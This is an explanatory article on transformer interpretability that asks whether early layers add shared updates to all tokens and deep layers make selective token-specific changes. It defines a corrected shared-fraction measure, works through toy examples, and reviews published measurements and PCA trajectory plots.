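# Shared and token-specific updates across the layers of a transformer

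## What the account claims about early and deep layers

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer changes every list by adding something to it. After the last layer, the model converts each list into a prediction of the next token. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers, and even much smaller models have a dozen or two.

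In one possible account, a transformer's layers work from coarse to fine. Early layers would add much the same change to every token, which puts rough, general information in place. Deep layers would leave most tokens nearly unchanged and make selective changes to a few, which fills in the details. Parts of this account have appeared in print, but no published study seems to state all of it, so it remains a hypothesis.

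### States and updates

To process the text "The river bank flooded", a model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a table called the embedding. For simplicity, this example treats each word as one token. In Pythia-410M, a small open model with 24 layers, each vector has 1,024 entries. At this point, "bank" has the same vector as in "The savings bank closed", ignoring any information about its position.

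The vector that the model holds for one token position at a given depth is the *state* of that position. Write $h_{l,t}$ for the state of position $t$ as it enters layer $l$. The layer then adds a vector to it:

$$h_{l+1,t} = h_{l,t} + \Delta_{l,t}$$

This is the residual equation, and $\Delta_{l,t}$ is the *layer update*. It follows that the state at any depth is the embedding plus every update so far:

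$$h_{l,t} = h_{0,t} + \Delta_{0,t} + \Delta_{1,t} + \dots + \Delta_{l-1,t}$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running sum the *residual stream* in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They think of it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Layers pass information to one another by adding to it and reading from it.

A layer's update is added to the state, but it can point against something already there and cancel it. Elhage and colleagues suspected that some parts of a model do this to free up space. A large update may therefore be a deletion. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) write in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* that the additive structure ensures that information survives as the layers refine it, which seems too strong given that updates can cancel what is already there.

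### The two parts of a layer

A layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and its update is the sum of what the two add.

Attention moves information between positions. To update "bank", an attention head (one of several that run in parallel, 16 per layer in Pythia-410M) gives a weight to every position up to and including "bank", with the weights summing to one. "Flooded" gets no weight because information in these models only flows forward through the text. The head multiplies the state at each weighted position by a learned matrix, takes the weighted average of the results, multiplies that average by a second matrix, and adds the result to the state of "bank". If "river" had most of the weight, the state of "bank" now contains some information about rivers.

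The feed-forward part, usually called the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), works on each position alone. Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, write it as

$$M(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

The feed-forward layer multiplies the state $x$ by a matrix $W_1$, adds a fixed vector $b_1$, and passes each entry through a simple non-linear function $\sigma$. It then maps the result back to the original size with $W_2$ and adds another fixed vector $b_2$. The matrices are the same at every position, but the outputs generally differ from token to token because the states differ.

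Both attention and the MLP can produce shared or token-specific changes. The MLP adds the vector $b_2$ unaltered at every position, so its update can be the same everywhere. Although attention acts across the whole text, it can add a different vector at each position because each position has its own weights. It adds the same vector everywhere only in special cases, such as when all positions put nearly all their weight on the same earlier token.

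*On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (Yoo, 2026) addresses the same broad question as the account, which is how states change between layers. Most earlier work asked what the states contain. The paper splits each layer's work into a tokenwise map, which computes a token's new state from its old state alone, and a remainder. A tokenwise map can move every token in a different direction, so an update can be mostly tokenwise without being mostly shared.

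Each layer normalises the state before attention or the MLP reads it. Layer normalisation, the classic method, subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale. In most modern models this affects only the copy that the layer reads, and the running state keeps its full length. The state therefore tends to grow with depth and each layer's share of it shrinks, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out. An update of length 2, added at right angles to a state of length 4, turns that state by about 27 degrees. The same update turns a state of length 40 by about 3 degrees, which barely changes the normalised copy that later layers read, so it makes sense to judge an update's size relative to the state it is added to.

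After the last layer, the model normalises the final state once more, multiplies it by the *unembedding* matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities.

The state of "bank" begins as a description of the current word and must end as a prediction of the next one. In a made-up example, attention in layer 0 might bring in information from "river", the MLPs of the next few layers might turn the mixture into something like "riverside", and the deep layers might move the state towards "flooded", "collapsed" and other words that could follow. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026) traces this shift from current word to next word in a trained model by decoding the state at each layer into a token. In its example, layers 0 to 6 mostly decode to the input words, and layers 21 to 26 mostly decode to the words that come next.

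### Models that the equation does not fit

Some recent designs replace the plain sum. Manifold-constrained hyper-connections, for example, keep several parallel streams per token and mix them with learned matrices at every layer. DeepSeek's V4-Pro and V4-Flash models use four such streams, according to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. The mixing alone can change the state, even if the layer's attention and MLP output nothing. *Ablate and Rescue* (Peng, Rai and colleagues, 2026) notes that most interpretability methods tacitly assume a single stream and don't apply directly to models with several.

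Attention Residuals, a design from the Kimi team, departs further from the plain equation. *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that each part of a layer receives a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier outputs, with weights that depend on the content. The difference between two successive states therefore reflects both the new output and the reweighting of old ones. Anyone testing the account on such models would first have to decide what counts as an update. Everything below assumes the plain equation.

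### Three predictions

The account bundles together three claims about a model:

1. **Common direction.** In early layers, the updates of different tokens point the same way. Layer 0 would add nearly the same vector to "The", "river", "bank" and "flooded".
2. **Selectivity.** In deep layers, a few tokens receive most of the change. A deep layer might rewrite "bank" and barely touch "The".
3. **Coarse to fine.** The model settles general information before details, for example that a verb comes next before it settles which verb.

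It is natural to hear these as one claim told three ways, but any of them can fail while the others hold. For common direction and selectivity, some made-up numbers show why. Suppose that states have just two entries, and compare the updates that four imaginary layers make to the example text:

| Layer | The | river | bank | flooded | Same direction? | Few tokens get most of the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
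| P | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | yes | no |
| Q | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | no | no |
| R | (0.1, 0) | (0.1, 0) | (3.7, 0) | (0.1, 0) | yes | yes |
| S | (0.1, 0) | (0, 0.1) | (−3.7, 0) | (0, −0.1) | no | yes |

The account expects early layers to look like P and deep layers to look like S. Layer Q is the easiest case to overlook. It changes every token by the same amount but in a different direction, so its updates are entirely token-specific but not selective. A model whose deep layers all looked like Q would refute the selectivity prediction, but a researcher who only checked whether updates differ between tokens might count it as a success for the account. Layer R is the opposite case, because its updates all agree in direction but nearly all the change is to "bank".

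The few tokens with large updates may also not be interesting ones. *Representation Dynamics Reveal Semantic Saliency and Similarity for Visual Token Pruning* (2026) measures update lengths for the image patches that a vision-language model treats as tokens, and compares the largest update in each layer with the median. A high ratio can come from isolated sink tokens, which draw a lot of attention and seem to serve the model's internal bookkeeping more than they describe their own patch. If a deep layer mainly updates a token like that, its updates are selective, but they hardly fill in details as the account describes.

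The coarse-to-fine prediction is separate from the other two because it concerns what the states mean, whereas they concern the lengths and directions of vectors. Information about a token can be general without being the same for every token. For example, that "river" is a noun and "flooded" is a verb are both general facts, but a layer has to make different updates at the two positions to record them. A model could therefore go strictly from coarse to fine while making token-specific updates from the first layer. A layer can also add the same vector to every token in every text, in which case the update is shared but carries no information about the text.

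This prediction is also the vaguest of the three, because "general" could mean several things. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) defends one version, in which early layers make guesses based on word frequency and later layers use the context to refine them. In this version, "coarse" means "common in the training text". In a second version, the grammatical category comes before the exact word, and in a third, the topic of the passage comes before the content of the sentence. Evidence for one version doesn't automatically support the others, so researchers have to specify in advance which one they are testing.

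The published proposal most similar to the whole account, with its shared change followed by token-specific change, is probably that of Nishikawa and colleagues. They propose that attention first reorganises the whole sequence and steers it towards a particular output, and that the MLPs then refine tokens individually, with different tokens settling at different depths. Their proposal could be entirely right even if the common-direction prediction is false, because "whole sequence" there means that positions influence one another. Attention could reorganise a sequence by moving every token a different way, as layer Q does.

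### Why it matters for interpretability

Running a model on a few thousand tokens produces a few thousand update vectors at every layer. Averaging them is a natural way to summarize them, but it works only for some kinds of layer. For layer P, the average update is (1, 0), which completely describes what the layer does. The average for layer R is also (1, 0), but it is badly misleading because three of the four tokens received a tenth of the average and "bank" received nearly four times the average. For layer Q, the average is (0, 0), and someone who saw only this average would wrongly conclude that the layer does nothing.

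If the account is right, averages work well for studying early layers, but in deep layers a researcher would have to look at single tokens to find, say, where the model resolves what "bank" refers to. If it is wrong about early layers, averages could obscure much of the processing there too. Nishikawa and colleagues argue more generally that statistics averaged over layers, tokens or inputs can obscure tokens that behave differently within the same layer.

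Averaging can also make a difference between kinds of token look like a division of labour between early and late layers, as *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026) describes. Its diagnostic disturbs different bands of layers and compares the results for whitespace tokens and content tokens. The same problem could affect any test of the account that pools commas, line breaks and nouns into a single curve over depth.

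### Which measurement tests which prediction

The *shared fraction* measures how much a layer's updates point in a common direction. It is the squared length of the average update divided by the average squared length of the individual updates. It also falls when the lengths are very unequal, as in layer R, so it needs a separate check on directions alone. The natural measure of selectivity is the *update fraction*, the share of token positions that a layer changes by more than a stated amount relative to their current state. Neither measure tests the coarse-to-fine prediction. Testing it requires reading information out of the middle layers, for instance with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier state to see what the model would predict at that point.

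The first two measures are worth computing at every depth because the account claims that early and deep layers differ. A high shared fraction in early layers would support the account only weakly if the fraction were just as high in deep layers.

None of these measurements establishes which changes the model needs. Subtracting the shared part of an early update in the residual equation doesn't show what the final state would be without it, because later layers take the altered state as input and compute non-linear functions of it. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that adding a vector $v$ to the state at one layer does not simply move the state several layers later by $v$, since every update in between may also change. To learn how the shared part affects the output, a researcher has to remove it and run the rest of the model again.

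## Splitting each update into a shared and a token-specific part

If early layers add much the same vector to every token, the average update of an early layer should look like most of the individual updates. Checking this on a real model takes a recording of its states and some arithmetic:

1. Run the model on a text of $T$ tokens, and save the state of every position before and after each layer.
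2. Subtract the state before the layer from the state after it. The difference is the layer update $\Delta_{l,t}$.
3. Average the layer's updates over all $T$ positions. This average, $\bar\Delta_l$, is the *shared part*.
4. Subtract the shared part from each update. What remains, $\delta_{l,t} = \Delta_{l,t} - \bar\Delta_l$, is the *token-specific part*.

The token-specific parts of a layer sum to zero, so the squared lengths of the two parts add up exactly:

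$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \|\Delta_{l,t}\|^2 = \|\bar\Delta_l\|^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \|\delta_{l,t}\|^2$$

The shared fraction $S$ is the share of the left-hand side that comes from the average update:

$$S = \frac{\|\bar\Delta_l\|^2}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \|\Delta_{l,t}\|^2}$$

It is 1 if every token receives the same vector and 0 if the updates cancel out. Because it uses squared lengths, a value of 0.25 means the average update is half as long as a typical one. For a large corpus, running sums of the vectors and of their squared lengths are enough to compute it, so the individual updates don't need to be stored.

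Even unrelated updates rarely cancel completely, so $S$ has a chance level above zero. To find it, write out the squared length of the sum of all updates:

$$T^2\,\|\bar\Delta_l\|^2 = \sum_t \|\Delta_{l,t}\|^2 + \sum_{s \neq t} \Delta_{l,s}\cdot\Delta_{l,t}$$

If the updates have nothing to do with one another, the dot products in the last sum average out to about zero. Only the squared lengths remain, and $S$ comes to about $1/T$. That is 0.25 for four tokens and 0.001 for a thousand. A simple correction moves the chance level to zero and leaves the maximum at 1:

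$$S_{\text{corr}} = \frac{T S - 1}{T - 1}$$

The corrected value is also the average dot product between the updates of two different tokens, divided by the average squared length of an update. If all updates are equally long, this is their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. This makes it possible to compare shared fractions with cosines, which published work reports much more often.

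### Three toy layers

Here are three made-up layers, each of which updates four tokens:

| Layer | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Average | $S$ | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.1) | (0.9, −0.1) | (1.1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| B | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | (0.2, 0) | (0.05, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 | −0.33 |

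Layer A matches the account's prediction for early layers. Its updates have an average squared length of 1.01, with 1 coming from the shared part and 0.01 from the token-specific parts.

Layer B has the same average squared length, 1.01, but nearly all of it comes from token 3. Its $S$ of 0.25 is exactly the chance level for four tokens, because the two nonzero updates are perpendicular, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the update is shared. The average, (0.05, 0.5), doesn't resemble any token's update.

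In layer C the updates cancel in pairs. The corrected value of −0.33 is the lowest possible with four tokens, and it means the updates point away from one another more than unrelated updates would. With a thousand tokens the lowest is −0.001, so negative values hardly matter in practice.

$S$ can fall sharply when one update is much longer than the rest. The four updates in layer R from the previous section all point the same way, yet $S$ is only 0.29 and the corrected value 0.06. Rescaling every update to length 1 before averaging raises layer R's $S$ to 1 and makes the corrected value exactly the average cosine similarity. But this directional version gives a tiny update as much weight as a huge one, so it makes sense to report both versions.

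### The same vector, the same rule or the same amount

A layer's changes can be "uniform" in three senses. The layer may add the same vector to every token, as layer A nearly does. It may apply the same rule to every token's state. Or it may change every token by the same amount, as layer C does with its four updates of length 1. The common-direction prediction and the shared fraction concern only the first sense.

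An MLP applies the same rule to every token, as do the tokenwise maps that Yoo fits to layers, but the updates to different tokens can still point in opposite directions. For example, the rule "halve the second entry" adds (0, −1) to the state (3, 2) and (0, 2) to the state (1, −4).

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that 99.6% of tokens are "approximately evenly updated in the middle" layers. The paper measures the angle by which each layer turns a token's state, so "evenly" means that each middle layer changes a given token by about the same amount. This doesn't show that different tokens share an update, because two tokens could turn by the same angle at every layer and never move in the same direction.

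The same rule does produce nearly the same vector when the states are already alike. If an early layer adds a large common component to all states, later MLPs receive similar inputs and may return similar outputs. A high shared fraction in layer 10 could therefore result from a common component added in layer 1.

### Which tokens to average over

For "bank" in "The river bank flooded", the shared part might be the average update over the four tokens of that text, over a million tokens of mixed text, or over every occurrence of "bank" in a corpus. Subtracting each of these averages removes something different from the update.

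Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, wrote the state of the token at position $t$ of text $c$ as a sum of four parts:

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \text{pos}_t + \text{ctx}_c + \text{resid}_{c,t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all texts and positions. Beyond this average, $\text{pos}_t$ is what the states at position $t$ share, $\text{ctx}_c$ is what the states in text $c$ share, and the last term is the remainder. Song and Zhong applied this decomposition to states, but it works equally well for updates. Each part of an update is the corresponding part of the state after the layer minus the corresponding part of the state before it.

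Averaging over a corpus leaves only $\mu$, but averaging over one text also keeps $\text{ctx}_c$. Suppose a layer adds (1, 0) to every token of a recipe and (−1, 0) to every token of a contract of the same length. The shared fraction is 1 within each text and 0 over both together. For texts of equal length, the pooled within-text fraction is never lower than the corpus fraction, because it includes whatever a text's tokens share through their topic. Song and Zhong found that $\text{ctx}_c$ carries topic information. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between the $\text{ctx}_c$ vectors of different texts was 0.44 within a topic cluster and 0.10 between clusters.

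Position causes a different problem. The position parts average out to zero within a text, so they end up in the token-specific part, even though any other word in the same place would have received them too. Song and Zhong compared the strongest direction of the position parts with that of the states, after subtracting $\mu$ from the states. The ratio was 0.84 for GPT-2 on web text but only 0.14 for Llama 2, so a large token-specific part in GPT-2 might mostly reflect the tokens' positions. Averaging over many texts at one fixed position avoids this problem.

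Updates can also be averaged over all occurrences of one vocabulary entry. For "bank", this average keeps the layer's usual update to the word but loses the effect of "river" coming before it.

| Average over | Ends up in the shared part | Ends up in the token-specific part |
|---|---|---|
| all positions of one text | what all texts share, topic of the text | position, word, context |
| all positions of a corpus | what all texts share | topic, position, word, context |
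| one position in many texts | what all texts share, position | topic, word, context |
| all occurrences of one word | what all texts share, the word's usual change | position, particular context |

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) provides some evidence on whether attention adds the same vector to every token. The paper tests how well the average state of each of the 1,000 most frequent tokens can be predicted at every depth from only the model's weights and the average attention from one vocabulary entry to another. In a "query-blind" version of the prediction, every token receives the same mixture of other tokens, so attention adds an identical vector to each. The paper calls this "pure drift".

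The query-blind predictions were worse than the full ones in GPT-2, Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-3-14B, and the differences between words mattered more in deeper layers. So attention's effect differs from word to word even after averaging over contexts. The trend with depth fits the account but isn't decisive evidence for it, because each layer's prediction builds on the previous one and early errors carry over. The comparison also can't be used to measure the size of the drift, because Adler and colleagues subtracted the common average from both predicted and measured states before scoring them. This was sensible for their purpose, but it removes what $S$ measures.

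### Other choices that change the result

A layer can have a low shared fraction even when its attention and MLP both have high ones, because the layer's shared part is the sum of theirs, and the two can cancel. This happens, for example, if attention adds (1, 0) to every token and the MLP adds (−1, 0) plus a small token-specific part.

Cancellation also happens between layers. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares the updates that successive layers make to the same token, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, the updates of adjacent layers partly oppose each other, with an average cosine of about −0.2. The effect is strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. A shared vector that layer 3 adds and layer 4 removes would raise $S$ in both layers but have no net effect, so the measurement is worth repeating over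 blocks of several layers.

The number of these reversals differs between tokens, so they probably aren't just one common vector being added and then removed. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newline goes through 12.4 reversals on average and the token "sustainability" through 7.6, counting every adjacent pair of layers with a cosine below −0.1.

**Raw or normalised states.** Later layers read normalised copies of the states, so a researcher might prefer to compare those copies before and after each layer. This can change $S$ a lot. If a layer adds the same vector to two tokens' states, one short and one long, $S$ is 1 on the raw states, but the normalised copies can change by very different amounts.

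The opposite can happen when a layer only lengthens the states. In *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, He, Zhang and Yan (2026) split each update into components parallel and perpendicular to the token's own state. They found substantial parallel components in every pretrained model they measured. Their split treats each token separately, while the shared fraction compares tokens, so neither measure can replace the other. But parallel updates can inflate $S$. If a layer lengthens every state by 10%, the updates have the same shared fraction as the states. In a model whose states already have a lot in common, the layer would have a high $S$ without adding anything new. Its update would be zero if measured between normalised states.

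**Sink tokens.** A single extreme token can hide a shared update. Suppose 999 tokens receive (1, 0) and a sink token receives (0, 100). The shared fraction is 0.09 with the sink token and 1 without it. The directional version barely changes, since the sink token counts as only one token in a thousand.

The imbalance in real models can be severe. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) measured how the variance of the states is distributed over the positions of a text. In Mistral-7B, 5% of positions accounted for 68.4% of the variance, compared with 14.2% in Qwen2.5-7B and 15.8% in Llama-3.1-8B. The paper attributes this to Mistral's sliding-window attention, which limits how far back a token can attend, but a comparison of three models isn't really enough to separate that from other differences between them.

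The first token of a text needs particular care. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, the 0.4% of tokens that the middle layers hardly change were first tokens of documents. Patrawala and colleagues likewise found no reversals on Llama's start-of-text marker and only one on Gemma's. It is safest to compute $S$ with and without such tokens and report both values.

**An untrained model for comparison.** A model with random weights can also have a high shared fraction. At the start of training, attention heads spread their weight almost evenly, so each position receives roughly the average of the vectors up to that point. The averages at positions 900 and 1,000 are very similar because they have 900 vectors in common. For a sequence of 1,000 unrelated vectors of equal length, the average cosine between the outputs at two positions is about 0.67, and $S$ is about 0.27. Both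 are far above chance. A high shared fraction in a trained model's early layers should therefore be credited to learning only if it exceeds that of the same layers with random weights.

Checkpoints from training would be even better. Adler and colleagues replaced every attention head with its average over the corpus in Pythia models of three sizes. This didn't change the models' loss on real text early in training, but it did later. So attention depends more on the particular context as training goes on. The shared part of an update doesn't necessarily shrink, though, because both parts can grow together.

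### What researchers have measured in updates

No published study seems to report the shared fraction of whole-layer updates at each depth of a large language model, or even the average cosine similarity between different tokens' updates, though some partial measurements exist.

The closest measurement is in an appendix to *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) ran 44 short texts through four sizes of GPT-2 and computed the average cosine similarity between all pairs of vectors in each layer, separately for the states, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs. The average for the attention outputs was above zero in every layer, but lower than for the states. The MLP outputs showed some common direction mainly in the penultimate layer.

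If shared updates belonged to early layers, the cosines should start high and fall for at least one of the two components. In GPT-2, however, attention has a common direction at all depths, and the MLPs have one mostly near the end. These results fit poorly with the account but don't refute it, because the two outputs might combine differently in the sum, and the averages include every token, even sinks and repeated words. The averages also include pairs of positions from the same text as well as pairs from different texts, so topic may contribute.

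A measurement from one early layer of a larger model suggests the opposite. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied how Llama2-7B combines fragments into words, such as "po" and "or" into "poor". They recorded what attention in layer 1, the second layer, adds at the second fragment. For words with different first fragments, the outputs had an average cosine of 0.739. If the outputs are about equally long, that corresponds to a corrected shared fraction of around 0.74.

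The value may be this high because the inputs are so short. Each input consists of a start marker and two fragments, so attention at the second fragment covers only three positions, and the start marker is the same for every word. Attention to the start marker could supply much of the shared part. In ordinary text, where attention can cover hundreds of positions, the value might be much lower, but it might stay high if most heads attend to the start marker anyway.

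A layer's total attention update can be mostly shared even when some of its heads write mostly token-specific vectors. In the same data, Busigin and Pinter looked separately at the three heads that pass on most of the information about the first fragment. For words with different first fragments, the average cosines between these heads' outputs were only 0.144, 0.214 and 0.231.

As a baseline for their reversals, Patrawala and colleagues also compared different tokens, one from each of two adjacent layers. The average cosine was −0.00375. This average equals the dot product of the two layers' mean directions, so it is near zero if those means are perpendicular or if either is close to zero in length. Both layers could still have a high shared fraction.

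### Why states have a common direction

Much more is known about states than about updates. The states of unrelated tokens often have a high cosine similarity, as if they lay in a narrow cone. Ethayarajh described this *anisotropy* in several language models in 2019, and *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) extends one of his experiments to more architectures.

The formula for $S$ also works for states, with $h$ in place of $\Delta$. In *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured $\sqrt{S}$ for states in Qwen3-0.6B, which is the length of the average vector divided by the root-mean-square length of the individual vectors. They were interested in this ratio because a large common component produces extreme entries, which are a problem when each number has only four bits. The ratio generally increased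 during training, most in early and middle layers. In the deepest layer, near the end of training, almost every token's vector had a positive cosine with the average vector.

It is tempting to conclude that the early and middle layers of this model add a large shared vector. But a common direction in the states can grow in two ways. Take two tokens with states (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose shared fraction is 0.5:

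| Updates | New states | Shared fraction of the new states | Shared fraction of the updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | (2, 1) and (2, −1) | 0.8 | 1 |
| (0, −0.5) and (0, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) | 0.8 | 0 |

The first layer adds a common vector to every token's state, and the second halves the differences between the tokens' states. The shared fraction of the states is not enough to distinguish the two layers.

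Jorgensen and colleagues found that the states in GPT-2 Large and XL have little common direction at first but develop more over the first few layers, so the common direction in these models doesn't come from the embedding. The layers seem more likely to create it by adding a common vector than by merely removing differences between the states. Removing differences alone would shorten the states, but Song and Zhong report that the average length of GPT-2's states grows more than a hundredfold from the first layer to the last. This is weak evidence, since a few sink tokens could account for much of that growth.

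At first sight, Llama models also fit the idea of an early shared change. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that the cosine similarity of their states rises sharply in the second layer and then falls. The rise is in the same place as Busigin and Pinter's high cosine between attention outputs, and the fall would follow if later updates were more token-specific. But Jorgensen and colleagues found much less of a shared direction in Llama 2 than in GPT-J, so the size of the effect differs a lot between models.

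Researchers disagree about where the common direction comes from, and their explanations have different consequences for the updates:

- Rare and unused tokens may be responsible. In work that *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* summarises, training keeps pushing the vectors of such tokens in one consistent direction, and all representations drift with them. Subtracting the average leaves the vectors spread almost evenly. If the drift is already in the embedding, the layers need not add anything shared.
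- Attention may favour certain positions regardless of content. *Token Homogenization under Positional Bias* (2025) argues that if every token attends mostly to the first one, layer after layer, all states move towards it, although residual connections prevent a complete collapse. This predicts shared updates from attention, possibly at every depth.
- The cause may lie in how models learn. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, argue that training strengthens a few directions that the representations already occupy. They found unusually large gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust weights, along such directions. This concerns concentration in a few directions, which can occur without one shared vector.

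Cao and colleagues report that early in training, both attention and the MLP strengthened the common component of the states. Late in training, the MLP did most of the strengthening, while attention mainly changed that component's direction. This fits poorly with the GPT-2 results, where attention outputs had a common direction in every layer and MLP outputs had hardly any before the penultimate layer. However, the models and measures differ, and an MLP can also strengthen a common component by removing differences between tokens, as in the second row of the table.

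### Position and content in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Since every image has the same grid, it is easy to separate what a patch owes to its place from what it owes to the picture. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) adapts Song and Zhong's method to do this:

$$h_l^{(p)}(x) = \mu_l + \mu_{\text{pos}}^{(p)} + \mu_{\text{content}}^{(p)}(x)$$

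The first term is the average over all images and patches at layer $l$. The second is the average over images at patch position $p$, minus the first. The third is the remainder for image $x$. Only the first term is the same for every patch. The second term is the same for every image but differs across the grid, so it would count as token-specific if the shared fraction were computed within one image.

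The study applied the split to 5,000 images and two models with 12 layers each: ViT-B/16, trained on labelled images, and DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels. To check the split, it trained linear classifiers to predict a patch's position in the grid. The classifiers were almost perfectly accurate on the full states in early layers and about 20% accurate in the deepest ones. They did no better than guessing on the content term at any depth, so the split had removed the position information that a linear classifier can use.

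In ViT-B/16, the position terms collapse from a two-dimensional grid to something close to a line by layer 5, while in DINOv2 the grid remains through the last layer. The content terms also account for most of the matching between patches that determines the attention weights, particularly in deeper layers. This resembles a move from general layout to particular content, but the position terms differ from patch to patch, so it isn't evidence for a common direction.

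In DINOv2, the full states of early and late layers correlate quite strongly, but their content terms correlate much less. A persistent position term hides much of the change in content, which makes the layers in between seem to change less than they do. In ViT-B/16, removing the position term makes little difference, and the content terms of early and late layers remain highly correlated.

The published results cover the states and the matching between patches, but not the shares of mean, position and content in each layer's update. Those shares can be calculated from the same recordings by subtracting each term at one layer from the same term at the next.

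## Plotting token trajectories with principal components

The shared fraction compresses a whole layer into one number. To see how tokens move, a researcher can plot their trajectories, but a state in Pythia-410M has 1,024 entries and a page has two dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the usual way to choose which two directions to draw. It takes a set of vectors and works as follows:

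1. Average the vectors, and subtract the average from each one.
2. Find the direction along which the results vary most. This is the first principal component.
3. Among the directions perpendicular to the first, find the one with the most remaining variance. This is the second component, and later components follow in the same way.
4. Draw each vector as a point, using its coordinates along the first two components.

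Each component accounts for a share of the total variance, and a plot of two components captures the sum of their shares. PCA ranks directions by variance alone, so very different datasets can have the same components. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, illustrate this with a single cloud of points, a mixture of several clouds and a line drawing of a dinosaur.

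### Three ways to use PCA on a transformer

Principal components can be computed from the states of all layers pooled together, the states of one layer at a time, or the updates. A made-up example shows how much this choice matters. Four tokens enter layer 0 with states (0, 6, 0), (0, 2, 0), (0, −2, 0) and (0, −6, 0). Layer 0 adds 1 to the third entry for the first and last tokens and subtracts 1 from it for the other two. Layers 1 and 2 then each add (10, 0, 0) to every token. This model does the opposite of what the account predicts, since its first layer's update is purely token-specific and its later layers' updates are purely shared.

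| PCA on | Layer 0 | Layers 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| states pooled over all layers | no visible change | parallel lines |
| each layer's states separately | visible | no visible change |
| each layer's updates, average subtracted | visible | no visible change |
| each layer's updates, average kept | visible | visible as one direction |

In the pooled plot, the first component is the shared drift from layers 1 and 2, which accounts for 77% of the variance. The second is the difference between the starting states, which accounts for 22%. Although the plot shows 99% of the variance, the four tokens seem not to move in layer 0 because that layer's changes lie in the 1% the plot leaves out.

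Pooled PCA emphasizes a steady drift because drift accumulates. Suppose a token passes through 24 layers, and each update is a fixed vector plus a random one. The sum of the fixed vectors is 24 times as long as one of them, but the random vectors partly cancel, so their sum is only about five times as long as one. A fixed vector that makes up 7% of each update's squared length therefore accounts for about half of the variance along the path. All of this variance lies in one direction, which becomes the first component. The paths of different tokens will look parallel in the plot even if most of each update is token-specific.

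Fitting PCA to each layer separately has the opposite problem, because step 1 subtracts the layer's average state and so removes any vector that the layer adds to every token. The axes also change from layer to layer, and the sign of each component is arbitrary, so a token can jump across the plot even if its state has barely changed.

PCA on one layer's updates normally subtracts the average update, which is the shared part. Without that subtraction, the shared part remains. The first component's share of the squared length is then at least as large as the shared fraction, and can be much larger. For example, if half of the tokens receive the update (1, 0) and the other half receive (−1, 0), the first component accounts for all of the squared length, but the shared fraction is 0. PCA on updates also loses where the tokens started and ended. Most published trajectory plots use states, although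 *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* applies PCA to the angles of the steps.

### Parallel paths

Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, cut Thoreau's *Walden* into chunks of 50 tokens and ran thousands of them through GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers. They followed only the last token of each chunk and computed separate principal directions for each layer. They did not subtract the layer's average first, so any shared shift stayed in the data. The tokens' paths formed a tight bundle around their average path when plotted along the first three directions of the last layer.

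Two of the paper's checks weaken this apparent evidence for a common direction. GPT-2 with random weights also produced nearly parallel paths, which were straight. In the trained model, sequences of random tokens followed a path similar to that of real text, although a linear classifier could separate the two groups at every layer. Parallel paths therefore require neither training nor meaningful input. The observed paths also stay bundled through the whole model, whereas the account predicts that paths run parallel in early layers and separate later.

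To find out how many directions matter for the output, Sarfati and colleagues kept only the leading directions after each layer and compared the resulting predictions with the original ones. With 256 of the 1,024 directions, the two differed by about 10% as much as predictions for unrelated inputs do. Because the leading directions rotate slowly with depth, the researchers describe the paths as lying near a curved surface of about 256 dimensions. A three-dimensional plot leaves out most of these dimensions. The researchers also suggest that a token's meaning lies in how its path deviates from the average path, which would make the average path the least informative feature of the plot, although it is the most visible.

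They also predicted each path from the way the whole bundle rotates and stretches, and found that the variance of the errors grew by about 20% per layer. This could mean that deep layers make more token-specific changes, or the errors could have grown only because the states themselves get larger with depth.

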